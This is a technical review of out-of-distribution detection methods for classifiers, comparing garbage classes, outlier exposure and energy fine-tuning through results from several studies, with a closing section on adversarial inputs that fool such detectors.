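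The reversal disappears as the number of classes grows. If familiarity and top class probability stay the same, A and B would both score 0.55 with ten classes. With 100 classes, A would score 0.541 and B 0.505, almost the same as their largest known-class probabilities. Outlier exposure therefore distorts the ranking most in classifiers with few classes, such as one that labels a scan healthy or diseased.

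The merged score also hides whether the doubt comes from an unfamiliar picture or from difficulty telling the two animals apart. A picture with a familiarity of only 0.18 and a top class probability of 1 would get the same full output as picture A, with a score of 0.59 for one animal and 0.41 for the other. A garbage-class network would give A probabilities of 0.54 and 0.36 for the two animals and 0.10 for garbage, while the other picture would get 0.18, 0 and 0.82.

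Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which this loss of information makes detection impossible. A network has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side shows a national design, and the other is the same everywhere. For a photograph of the common side, an ideal classifier gives each of the K countries a probability of 1/K. If the outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the network to give the same probabilities for them, so the coins and the chips have identical outputs. A garbage class would easily separate them. Rejecting both is reasonable if the aim is only to avoid naming the wrong country, but a sorting machine might need to turn the coin over and throw the chip away.

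### The case against the garbage class

Dhamija and colleagues compared the designs by the percentage of known inputs a network classifies correctly when it may accept only a small share of unknown inputs. An unknown input counts as accepted if any known class has a probability above a threshold. A known input counts as correct only if the right class has the largest probability and exceeds the same threshold. The table gives these percentages.

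| Known and unknown inputs | Unknown inputs accepted | Ordinary softmax | Garbage class | Entropic open-set | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Devanagari | 0.1% | 0 | 44.0 | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Digits, Devanagari | 1% | 7.8 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.1% | 29.5 | 30.2 | 23.4 | 33.9 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 1% | 46.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 classes | 0.1% | 7.1 | 16.0 | 17.8 | 18.7 |
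| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 classes | 1% | 23.4 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 36.0 |

The digits give the strongest result against the garbage class. At the strictest of these thresholds, flat-probability training doubled the share of digits that the network could classify. A limit of 0.1 percent lets through only about ten of the 10,032 Devanagari characters, so a handful of confidently misread characters can ruin a network's result. With a limit of 10 percent, the network could classify 93.1 percent of the digits with the garbage class and 97.9 percent with the entropic open-set loss.

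Most of this advantage disappeared in the larger CIFAR-10 network, where the classes did not have to share a plane. On house numbers, the entropic open-set loss did worse than both the garbage class and ordinary training with no outside data. The objectosphere loss stayed slightly ahead of the garbage class at these limits, and multiplying its softmax score by the feature length raised its result on house numbers to 54.5 percent at the 1 percent limit. The results on photographs therefore support controlling the feature length more than making the probabilities flat.

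The comparison may also have understated how well the garbage class works, because Dhamija and colleagues scored it by its largest known-class probability. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found that one minus the garbage probability was much better at rejecting house numbers, although they used different outliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues also considered a reject class the weaker option. They wrote that outlier exposure could improve classifiers with a reject class, but that these were "not as competitive" as ordinary multiclass classifiers trained for flat probabilities. They gave no figures with this remark, so one can't tell how large the difference was or which score they used for the reject class.

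According to Vernekar and colleagues, *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* had also found that a garbage class worked worse than training for flat probabilities. For its flat-probability training, a second network learned to generate artificial outliers near the edge of the known data. Vernekar and colleagues suspected that these images left gaps around the known classes, which would harm a garbage class in particular. When they tried the generator on clusters of points in a plane, its outliers left parts of the edge uncovered.

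Later papers repeated this conclusion. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) summarised earlier work as showing that losses for flat probabilities had performed better than a separate output. Their own experiments on ImageNet and Places included a flat-probability loss but no separate garbage output. They also found that the special training methods they tested, including the flat-probability loss, did not considerably outperform ordinary training when the outside inputs were new classes from the same large dataset. The early preference for flat probabilities therefore rests on fewer independent comparisons than the number of papers suggests.

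### The case for the garbage class

Vernekar and colleagues' preference for a garbage class depends on where the outliers lie. In their experiment with outliers placed close around two clusters, only the garbage class correctly handled distant points. A network's probabilities stay flat far away only if all its known-class logits have the same slope along every ray from the origin, and nearby outliers do little to make those slopes equal.

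In a second experiment, Vernekar and colleagues drew the training outliers from across the whole square. They found that both designs worked and reported "no clear winner". They also accepted that Hendrycks and colleagues' outliers, which came from large collections, were not confined to the edge of the known data. Their argument gives no reason to prefer either design in that case.

Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used several garbage classes, ten for CIFAR-100 and five for the other datasets. They first trained an ordinary classifier, then continued training with outliers added. If the network's top class for an outlier was already a garbage class, that class became the outlier's label for the next update. Otherwise, the outlier got a random garbage label. The outlier score is the sum of the garbage probabilities.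 This design loosens the geometric constraint that Dhamija and colleagues objected to, because each garbage class has its own region and the regions together need not be convex.

Using a garbage class gave a higher average AUROC than outlier exposure, by 6.9 points for CIFAR-100, 1.8 for CIFAR-10, 1.3 for MNIST and 0.2 for house numbers. The CIFAR-100 gain varied greatly with the kind of out-of-distribution image.

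| Outside images | Outlier exposure | Ten garbage classes |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 82.9 | 95.8 |
| Textures | 84.2 | 89.8 |
| Places scenes | 82.7 | 89.1 |
| LSUN scenes | 79.5 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.5 | 77.7 |

On the images most like the known ones, the extra outputs made almost no difference. In the reverse test, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the outside data, the garbage classes had a higher AUROC than outlier exposure, 93.8 percent against 92.9 percent. But at the threshold that caught 95 percent of outside images, the garbage classes wrongly flagged 30.1 percent of known images, compared with 26.6 percent for outlier exposure.

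Thulasidasan and colleagues, who used a single garbage class, reported the largest differences. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, a threshold that caught 95 percent of LSUN scenes also flagged 0.1 percent of ordinary images, against 12.1 percent for outlier exposure. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 9.3 and 57.5 percent. But outlier exposure had a higher average AUROC for CIFAR-100 on house numbers (86.9 against 85.4 percent) and random noise (95.7 against 90.0 percent). Thulasidasan and colleagues counted these as ties because their own results varied so much between training runs.

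The outlier exposure figures in this image comparison come from the method's original paper. Both sets of experiments used the same network architecture and took outliers from Tiny Images, but their training schedules may have differed, which could explain part of the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned already trained networks, and they noted that including the outliers from the start can work better.

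Results for detecting images of house numbers give an idea of how much such details matter. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with the same architecture and outlier source, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 86.9 percent in its original paper and 82.9 percent in Mohseni and colleagues. The garbage-class designs had AUROCs of 85.4 percent in Thulasidasan and colleagues and 95.8 percent in Mohseni and colleagues. Outlier exposure is ahead only when the result from its original paper is compared with the one from Thulasidasan and colleagues.

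The text results were also mixed. Thulasidasan and colleagues tested three classifiers on five outside collections each, and outlier exposure had a higher AUROC than the garbage class in five of the 15 tests. For the film-review classifier, the garbage class's AUROC was 7 points higher than outlier exposure's on restaurant reviews but almost 18 points lower on image descriptions.

### Training both designs in the same way

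Bitterwolf and colleagues removed most of these differences by giving the two designs the same architecture, training schedule, image augmentation and outliers, and changing only the loss. They also computed a third score from the garbage-class network by dividing its garbage probability equally among the known classes, to match the formula for outlier exposure. The table gives the percentage of outside images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of ordinary ones, so lower is better. The first two columns use OpenImages as outliers. The last column is an average over five combinations of known and outlier data.

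| Training and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Five combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 53.0 | 67.6 | 60.8 |
| Outlier exposure | 15.2 | 35.0 | 19.5 |
| Garbage class, one minus garbage probability | 18.8 | 31.1 | 19.3 |
| Garbage class, largest known-class probability | 16.5 | 33.3 | 19.6 |
| Garbage class, outlier exposure formula | 16.6 | 33.4 | 19.6 |

The four methods that used outliers have overall averages within 0.4 points of one another and about 41 points better than the ordinary network's. No method was best in every combination. The last two rows are almost the same, which fits the arithmetic for pictures A and B when a classifier has ten or more classes. Accuracy on ordinary images also barely differed. With outlier exposure it was 95.1 percent on CIFAR-10 and 77.2 percent on CIFAR-100, and with a garbage class it was 95.2 and 77.6 percent.

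Neither design accepted any of the 300 LSUN classroom photographs, whether the known data was CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. This test was smaller than Thulasidasan and colleagues' test, and its outliers came from a different collection. Still, the result makes it doubtful that the extra output caused the earlier gaps of 12 and 48 points.

The choice of score mattered more than the choice of design for some kinds of image. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, outlier exposure accepted 47.4 percent of house numbers and 84.6 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs. The garbage class's results were closer to these when it was scored by its largest known-class probability than when it was scored by one minus the garbage probability. The second score did far better on house numbers and worse on CIFAR-10. The practical advantage of the garbage class is that its user can switch scores without retraining.

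Someone who wants a separate number for familiarity can also train an outlier detector that shares layers with the classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues multiplied such a detector's output by the largest class probability, and the resulting score accepted 18.4 percent on average over the five combinations. The detector can also learn from unlabelled images of known types, which neither a garbage class nor outlier exposure can use directly.

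Energy fine-tuning keeps the K outputs and represents how familiar an input is in the part of the logits that softmax ignores. Training penalises known inputs whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that, in the ideal case, this method gives the same class probabilities as an ordinary classifier and ranks inputs in the same order as one minus the garbage probability. In their experiments it accepted 18.6 percent of outside images for CIFAR-10 and 35.9 percent for CIFAR-100, close to the rates for the other methods.

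### A test on diseased leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) found a much larger difference on photographs of apple leaves. The classifier sorted the leaves into five groups, four diseased and one healthy. The outliers were 1,600 images of other things, which earlier researchers had chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. The outside test images were cars, textures and flowers from collections not used in training. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

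| Training | Used the outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | No | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Independent outputs | No | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Garbage class | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

An AUROC of 41.5 percent means ordinary softmax tended to be more confident about flowers than about apple leaves. This figure is uncertain because the paper's text gives 58 percent for the same test, roughly what reversing the sign of the score would produce. The softmax baseline was poor on flowers under either figure.

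Shah left the garbage class out of the ranking and named energy fine-tuning the best practical method. Shah's reason was that a garbage class assumes known, labelled outliers from the beginning, which makes its result an approximate upper bound. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images and also needed them labelled as outliers. The garbage class used no extra information about the cars, textures or flowers, so its result belongs in the comparison.

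The result still doesn't show that the extra output caused the improvement. Outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning started from the finished leaf classifier, whereas the garbage-class network started from ImageNet weights. The garbage-class network also replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, so all the known classes could have low probabilities at once. This change alone, without any outliers, raised the AUROC on flowers from 41.5 to 79.4 percent, nearly as high as with outlier exposure.

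A fairer comparison would have included a network that kept five independent outputs and was trained to push all of them towards zero on the outliers. This kind of training had raised the average AUROC from 88.8 to 97.1 percent when Hendrycks and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10. The leaf study had no such network, so its results don't separate the effect of the sixth output from the effects of the loss and the starting weights.

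The known data may also have suited a garbage class. Apple leaves are a narrow subject, and the network only had to distinguish them from a varied set of other photographs. Distinguishing them from leaves of other crops would have been harder.

Shah found a practical drawback of outlier exposure. The network has to use the same five outputs to favor one class for leaves and to give equal probabilities for outliers, so the two parts of the loss conflict. When the outlier weight and the learning rate were too high, the network gave flat probabilities for leaves as well. Training with outliers from the start, which Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended, did not converge reliably on a dataset of about 10,000 images. Shah had to start from the already trained classifier, reduce the learning rate and train on classification alone for a while before adding the outlier loss.

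## Which inputs does a garbage class still miss or wrongly reject?

A garbage class misses an outside input that resembles the known classes more than the training outliers, and it wrongly rejects a known input that resembles the outliers more. Both errors follow from the formula for the ideal garbage probability, which compares how common an input is among the known classes and among the outliers. The choice of outlier data therefore largely determines which errors a network makes. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with outlier exposure, which trains on the same kind of data and shares most of these failures.

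### New classes that resemble the known ones

Li and colleagues trained a network on two known classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. They tested it on the other 96 classes and used BERT, a language model, to estimate from the class names how closely each test class was related to the training classes. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which are close to cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

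This is a harsh test, because two classes are too few to represent everything that is neither a keyboard nor a porcupine. Including a few rodents among the outliers would have pushed the network to learn how porcupines differ from other rodents. Li and colleagues conclude that a garbage class works only if the outliers closely resemble the outside inputs the network will later receive. They consider this unrealistic for tasks such as autonomous driving, where unfamiliar things differ each time.

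Experiments with large outlier collections show better results, but they also show the weakness with similar classes. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, that Hendrycks and colleagues measured before and after outlier exposure. The outliers for the Places classifier came from ImageNet-22K, a collection of photographs in about 22,000 classes, with the 1,000 classes of the usual ImageNet removed. Those for the CIFAR classifiers came from Tiny Images.

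| Known data | Outside images | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places scenes | Textures | 66.6 | 91.4 |
| Places scenes | ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 63.0 | 86.5 |
| Places scenes | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 73.8 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 88.4 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |

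The Places classifier became much better at detecting ImageNet photographs, which came from the same collection as its outliers but showed different classes. It improved very little on new kinds of scene. At the threshold that caught 95 percent of the new scenes, it also flagged 87.5 percent of the known ones, compared with 87.3 percent before training on outliers. CIFAR-10 is the exception among the similar classes, perhaps because Tiny Images contains many everyday objects and animals like those in CIFAR-100.

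### Digits, letters and photographs

Training on outliers can help a classifier reject inputs that look nothing like those outliers. Dhamija and colleagues trained a digit classifier with handwritten letters as outliers, which also made it better at rejecting CIFAR-10 photographs. At a threshold that accepted 0.1 percent of the photographs, it classified 95.5 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 86.2 percent for a network trained without outliers. The gain on printed letters was larger, from 34.0 to 71.8 percent.

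The protection did not work in the other direction. When Dhamija and colleagues used CIFAR photographs as outliers, the digit classifier did not become robust to letters. They explain that letters are much more similar to digits than photographs are. A network can tell a photograph from a digit by the background alone, without learning the shapes of digits. A letter, like a digit, consists of strokes on a plain background, so the network has to learn which shapes are digits in order to reject it.

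This seems to conflict with Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that training outliers need not resemble the test inputs. They trained a classifier of house numbers with ordinary photographs as outliers. At the threshold that caught 95 percent of icons and emojis, this cut the share of house numbers wrongly flagged from 11.4 to 0.3 percent. For photographed letters the share fell from 6.4 to 0.1 percent, so the photographs did protect a digit classifier against letters.

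The two results are consistent if outliers have to be close to the known data. House numbers are colour photographs with shadows and cluttered backgrounds, so they are harder for the network to separate from other photographs than MNIST's plain digits are. Hendrycks and colleagues report that closeness between the outliers and the known data can matter a great deal. When they used photographs as outliers for an MNIST classifier, its average precision at detecting outside inputs rose from 94.2 to 97.0 percent. This is compatible with the failure on letters, because an average over several kinds of outside input can rise even if one kind remains hard to detect.

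### Learning the wrong difference

A network can learn to reject outliers by any feature that separates them from the known data, even one unrelated to the classes. Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to known images. The classifier quickly memorised the noise's statistical pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of input. The noisy images still showed the known classes, so the network could only learn to reject the noise.

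Similarly, if every text outlier comes from Wikipedia, a network can learn to recognise Wikipedia's formatting and ignore the subject. Hendrycks and colleagues found that processing the outlier text to look more like the known text significantly improved detection. For one model, which read text character by character, they converted the Wikipedia text to lower case and removed every character that did not occur in the known text, because a single capital letter or unusual symbol could have revealed the source.

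When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to outliers that were difficult for the network, it became better at detecting the hardest outside inputs but slightly worse at detecting noise. So outliers close to the known data don't teach a network to reject everything it should, even though letters worked very well as outliers for digits.

### How many outliers, and how varied?

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, counting outside inputs as positives. Their tests used one outside input for every five known ones, so random scores would give an average precision of about 17 percent.

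| Outlier classes | Average precision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 78.5 |
| 30 | 85.1 |
| 50 | 85.3 |

Adding more than 50 classes barely helped. The experiment doesn't fully separate variety from quantity, because each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so adding classes would normally add images too. Two other results from the same paper are better evidence that variety matters. Limiting the outliers to 50,000 pictures from Tiny Images made detection only negligibly worse. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images, but they cover only ten classes, and using it as the outlier data for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved on ordinary training.

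The exact source seems to matter less if it is varied enough. For the film-review classifier, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg raised the average AUROC from 89.3 to 90.1 percent.

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, found that far fewer images can be enough. They studied anomaly detection, in which one class counts as normal and the network has to detect everything else, so a garbage-class network is a two-way classifier. They trained such classifiers on 30 ImageNet classes, one at a time, with random photographs of other things as outliers. With the full outlier collection, the average AUROC was 97.7 percent. About 256 random outliers were enough to beat the 91.6 percent reached by the best earlier method that did not start from a pretrained network.

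Liznerski and colleagues also tried training with a single outlier image. For ten of the ImageNet classes, the best single image gave the two-way classifier an average AUROC of 75.5 percent. A one-class method, which trains the network to place normal images near a fixed point in feature space and outliers away from it, reached 79.3 percent. For that method, the best single image worked about as well as 32 random ones. But the search that found these images used the test results, so nobody could have chosen them in advance. The worst images found by the same kind of search gave the two-way classifier an AUROC of 26.3 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

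The result also depends on having only one known class. When Liznerski and colleagues treated all the classes but one as normal, the networks needed more outliers to do well. An ordinary classifier with a garbage class also has many known classes, so their reversed task is probably the better guide to how many outliers it needs.

For some tasks, more outlier photographs don't help. Liznerski and colleagues tested their classifiers on manufactured objects such as screws and bottles, where the anomalies were defects. Photographs of cats and trucks teach a network very little about such defects. With all of ImageNet-22K as outliers, the two-way classifier had an AUROC of about 66 percent, while the best specialised method had about 99 percent.

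Outliers very close to the normal class were not always the most useful. In the single-image experiments, pictures with colours similar to the normal class appeared more often among the worst choices. Liznerski and colleagues suggest that the usual advice to prefer outliers near the known data may not hold when there are very few outliers.

A network with broad earlier training depends less on the outliers. Liznerski and colleagues also tested 200 species of bird, treating one species as normal and the others as anomalies. Two-way classifiers trained from scratch, with ImageNet-22K as outliers, averaged 84.1 percent. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, reached 97.1 percent when given only the name of the normal species and no outliers. Further training with outliers raised this to 97.5 percent. CLIP may have seen many of these species before, so the test doesn't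 show how it would handle a new one. On MNIST digits, CLIP scored only 59.0 percent without outliers and 96.0 percent with handwritten letters as outliers.

### Known classes under new conditions

A network can also learn to reject too much. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, using photographs from 597 other classes as outliers. They then tested how well the networks classified the known classes in three sets of unfamiliar images. Two of the sets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, contain photographs of the same kinds of object from other collections. The third contains CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and fog. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than 10 percent, averaged over three training runs. It improved detection of new classes in most tests, but not of MNIST digits.

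Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly, but other results show that this loss is not inevitable. Hendrycks and colleagues reported an error rate of 5.16 percent with ordinary training, 5.27 percent after further training with outliers, and 4.26 percent when outliers were included from the start. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise measured about 95 percent accuracy with outlier exposure.

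The choice of outliers may have made the loss on unfamiliar images worse. The outliers came from ImageNet, as did STL-10 and part of CINIC-10. If a network learns to give flat probabilities for anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet photograph, it may do the same for an ImageNet photograph of an airplane. This can't explain the loss on corrupted images, since those are altered CIFAR-10 pictures.

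In theory, outlier exposure should not lower accuracy, because its ideal output mixes the class probabilities with a uniform distribution, which leaves the known classes in the same order. The drop in accuracy must therefore come from the trained network not reaching this ideal. Possibly, when the probabilities for a blurred dog are almost equal, a small error is enough to put "cat" first.

Li and colleagues didn't repeat this test with a garbage class. A garbage class would probably reject many of the same images, but its output might be easier to use. If a blurred picture of a dog gets 0.70 for garbage, 0.20 for "dog" and 0.10 for "cat", the system rejects it, but a reviewer can still see that "dog" was the known class with the highest score.

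Li and colleagues argue that many users want a network to cope with a noisy image or a scan from a new hospital, and that training it to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs can work against this.

### Known classes among the outliers

Large image collections from the internet usually contain some pictures of the known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed all the pictures in Tiny Images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets, but the 80 million pictures probably include other photographs of the same classes. The network is then trained to classify some pictures of cats as cats and others as garbage.

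By the formula for the ideal garbage probability, this matters more when there are more outliers per known example. Suppose that one tenth of the outliers are pictures of cats and dogs just like the known ones, and that none of the other outliers could be mistaken for a cat or dog. With equal numbers of known examples and outliers, the ideal garbage probability for an ordinary cat picture rises from 0 to about 0.09. With ten outliers per known example, it rises to 0.5, because such pictures are then as common among the outliers as among the known examples.

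Contamination of this kind doesn't change the ranking of inputs, though. For every input, it multiplies the ratio of the input's frequency among the outliers to its frequency among the known examples by 0.9, then adds 0.1, which keeps the ratios in the same order. In an ideal network, a threshold set on fresh known images would therefore correct the problem.

Real contamination is less even. The outliers may contain many cats and no dogs, which raises the garbage probability only for cats. These cats may also look different from the known ones, for example because they come from another website. The network can then learn to treat cats that look like the outlier cats as garbage, which makes it more likely to reject known classes under new conditions. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this danger in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*,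 arguing that training on uncleaned outliers makes a network focus on superficial differences between datasets and ignore what the pictures show.

One experiment with CIFAR-10 classifiers used Tiny ImageNet as an unlabelled pool, which included pictures of the known classes. The test pictures were sorted by content, so a dog from any collection counted as known. The table gives the AUROC and the share of outside images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of known ones, both as percentages.

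| Training | Outside images accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 46.0 | 92.9 |
| Outlier exposure with the whole pool | 50.5 | 88.9 |
| Outlier exposure after filtering | 13.1 | 97.5 |

The first two rows appear to come from different implementations, so they don't prove that the uncleaned pool did harm. But they show none of the large gains that outlier exposure brought in other experiments.

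Peng and colleagues filter unlabelled pictures by the classifier's own energy score, starting after 30 passes through the known data. The method adds a picture to the training set under its predicted label if it scores higher than 90 percent of the known examples. It treats a picture that scores in the range of the lowest 30 percent as an outlier, and leaves out everything in between. It repeats this sorting during training, then trains a second time on the last selection. Without the middle group, the network accepted 20.5 percent of outside images, so leaving out doubtful pictures seems to help.

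The method relies on the score it is meant to improve, and bad cut-offs can make results worse. When Peng and colleagues lowered the first cut-off from 90 to 60 percent and the second from 30 to 2 percent, the network accepted 87.4 percent of outside images, far more than with no outliers. Filtering was also less effective with 100 known classes. On CIFAR-100, the network accepted 60.4 percent of outside images with filtering, compared with 80.1 percent with outlier exposure on the whole pool.

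### Artificial outliers

Artificial outliers could remove the need to collect and clean real ones. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* generates outlier images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). Hendrycks and colleagues ran its public code, then trained the resulting network further with real outliers. The table shows the percentage of known images each network wrongly flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95 percent of outside images, followed by the AUROC.

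| Known data | No outliers | GAN outliers | GAN outliers, then real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.3 (88.1) | 37.3 (89.6) | 11.8 (97.2) |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6 (67.2) | 66.2 (69.3) | 49.0 (77.9) |

The GAN's pictures improved the AUROC slightly but made the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 worse. Adding real outliers helped far more. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the GAN, because its inventors tuned a separate network for each kind of outside image, using samples of those images. Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and one network for all the tests, which is closer to real use, where the outside images aren't known in advance. They did not try the GAN on larger photographs or text, because GANs of this type could not generate them reliably.

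Network inversion, a method from 2025 and 2026, generates outliers from the classifier itself. It reconstructs inputs from the classifier's outputs, adds them to the garbage class and retrains the classifier. This should correct mistakes such as confidently classifying a meaningless picture as a cat, but the reconstructions can only reflect features that the classifier already uses. If it can't distinguish dogs from cats, training on its reconstructed cats is not particularly likely to teach it the difference. And if the reconstructions come to look like real cats, adding them contaminates the garbage class.

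Artificial outliers are more promising when people know roughly what an anomaly will look like. For example, it is easier to imitate a defect on a screw than to imitate everything that isn't a screw. Liznerski and colleagues note that several of the leading methods for finding manufacturing defects train on artificial anomalies.

### An unfamiliar attack on a computer network

These errors matter in intrusion detection because attackers keep developing new methods. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) trained small neural networks with one output for whether a record of network traffic was an attack and another for the type of attack. To simulate a new kind of attack, the tests left one family of attacks out of training at a time. The networks in these tests had no garbage class. Instead, they gave no attack type when the maximum softmax probability was below 50 percent.

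On CIC-IDS2017, a standard collection of traffic records, this threshold almost never worked. The networks labelled an average of 94.5 percent of the records from the missing families as normal traffic. For port scans, in which an attacker looks for ways into a system, the median probability of the chosen label was 100 percent to three decimal places. When the threshold was raised to 99 percent, the networks declined only 17.8 percent of the unfamiliar records on average. On a second collection, UNSW-NB15, the same change raised the average from 37.5 to 97.3 percent, so a threshold that works on one collection may be useless on another.

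Santillana then added labelled examples of each missing family to the training data as outliers. On UNSW-NB15, the networks now declined 87.9 percent of these records at the 50 percent threshold, with almost no loss in naming the known attacks. On CIC-IDS2017 they still declined none, but the separate attack output improved greatly, with its AUROC for port scans rising from 42.6 to 99.1 percent. Santillana had attributed the original failure to the data, arguing that the individual records of a port scan look like harmless traffic. The improvement suggests that the records did contain a usable difference, but that nothing in the original training rewarded the network for learning it. Such examples become available only after someone has recognised the attack, so they can't help against its first appearance.

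In one malware test, the network had a garbage class trained on about 2.2 million files without a known family label. The test files came from later weeks than the training files, and some malware families had changed in the meantime. The network recognised only 12.9 percent of the files from one such family, Wacatac, and put 85 percent in the garbage class. It also put 78 percent of the files from Grandoreiro, a family with very few training examples, in the garbage class.

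Santillana counts this as a success because the network avoided naming the wrong family and its separate output still detected malware with an overall AUROC of 99.7 percent. For an analyst who needs to know which family has infected a computer, though, these are wrong rejections of known classes. Removing the garbage class raised the macro-F1 score, which averages a combination of precision and recall over the known families, from 75.5 to 86.7 percent. The score excludes files whose correct answer is "unknown", so it falls when the garbage class wrongly rejects known files but doesn't rise when the class correctly rejects unknown ones.

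## What happens when the input is chosen to deceive?

An AUROC measures how well a detector ranks randomly drawn inputs, but an opponent chooses inputs to deceive it. If one in a thousand versions of a picture passes as familiar, a random test sample will rarely include it, while someone who can try thousands of versions will almost certainly find it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, therefore judge a detector by its worst case. They count it as failing on an outside image if it accepts any version of that image within a set of allowed changes.

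Even a small search for deceptive inputs makes detection much worse. Chen and colleagues made 75 versions of each outside image, using changes such as noise, blur and weather effects, and kept the version that the detector scored as most familiar. The search needs only the detector's output. For a CIFAR-10 network, it lowered the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 91.8 to 58.4 percent. At the threshold that accepted 95 percent of ordinary images, the detector accepted half of the outside images before the search and nearly all of them after it.

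An opponent who knows the network's weights can move a logit much further than random noise can. Suppose that an invisibly small change to any one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image moves some logit up or down by 0.005. Random changes to all the numbers mostly cancel out, and the logit typically moves by about 0.3. If the opponent chooses every change to push the logit the same way, it moves by about 15. Testing with random noise would therefore hardly reveal this weakness.

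### Three kinds of deceptive input

Some deceptive images are meaningless. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed that networks can confidently label pictures that people can't recognise as anything. Hein and colleagues later did the same with nearly white pictures made from noise. A person looking at such a picture will at least notice that something is wrong.

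An opponent can also slightly alter an image of a known class, such as a photograph of a dog, so that the network assigns a high probability to "cat". A threshold on the softmax probability can't catch this error because the wrong class scores above it. Ordinary training doesn't teach the network to put such an image in a garbage class either, because the image still shows a known class.

The third possibility is to alter an unfamiliar image so that the classifier treats it as familiar. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives the example of a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes. An ordinary classifier was overconfident about the photograph, while a network trained with outlier exposure had low confidence. After a change of at most 1 percent of the pixel range, the network trained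 with outlier exposure became overconfident too. Chen and colleagues give the example of a mailbox that a traffic-sign classifier could mistake for a speed limit sign.

### Unaltered photographs that fool classifiers

Some natural photographs deceive networks without any alteration. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 2,000 of them in a dataset called ImageNet-O. They started with ImageNet-22K, removed the 1,000 usual ImageNet classes, and kept pictures that a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, assigned to a known class with high confidence. They then selected clear pictures by hand. One shows a Tyrannosaurus, which resembles ImageNet's triceratops but belongs to no known class. (Shah later used such photographs as training outliers for the apple leaf classifier.)

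The test measures the area under the precision-recall curve, with outside images as positives. Random scores would give about 16.7 percent. The maximum softmax probability reached 16.2 percent with a ResNet-50 and 16.1 percent with DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. The ResNet-50 result is partly explained by the use of that type of network to select the images, but DenseNet-121 was not used in the selection. Different networks therefore fail on some of the same images. The best result, from a vision transformer, was 24.8 percent.

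The largest logit performed slightly worse than the softmax probability across more than ten networks. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on about ten times as much data raised the result to 21.9 percent, but that data overlapped with ImageNet-O.

ImageNet-O leaves out the pictures on which the ResNet-50 had low confidence, so these figures measure performance on some of the hardest cases. They don't mean that softmax scores are useless against new classes in general, but the hardest cases are the relevant ones when an opponent can choose among many photographs.

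### Why a garbage class fails too

The garbage probability is another output of the same differentiable network. An attacker who can calculate how each pixel affects the "cat" logit can do the same for the garbage logit. Suppose a picture of a teapot has a garbage logit of 10 and a highest known-class logit of 2, giving a garbage probability above 0.999. If the attacker lowers the garbage logit by 15 without changing the highest known-class logit, the garbage probability falls below 0.001.

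The formula for the ideal garbage probability offers little protection against carefully altered pictures. These pictures almost never occur among the known examples or the outliers, so ordinary training does little to determine the network's output on them.

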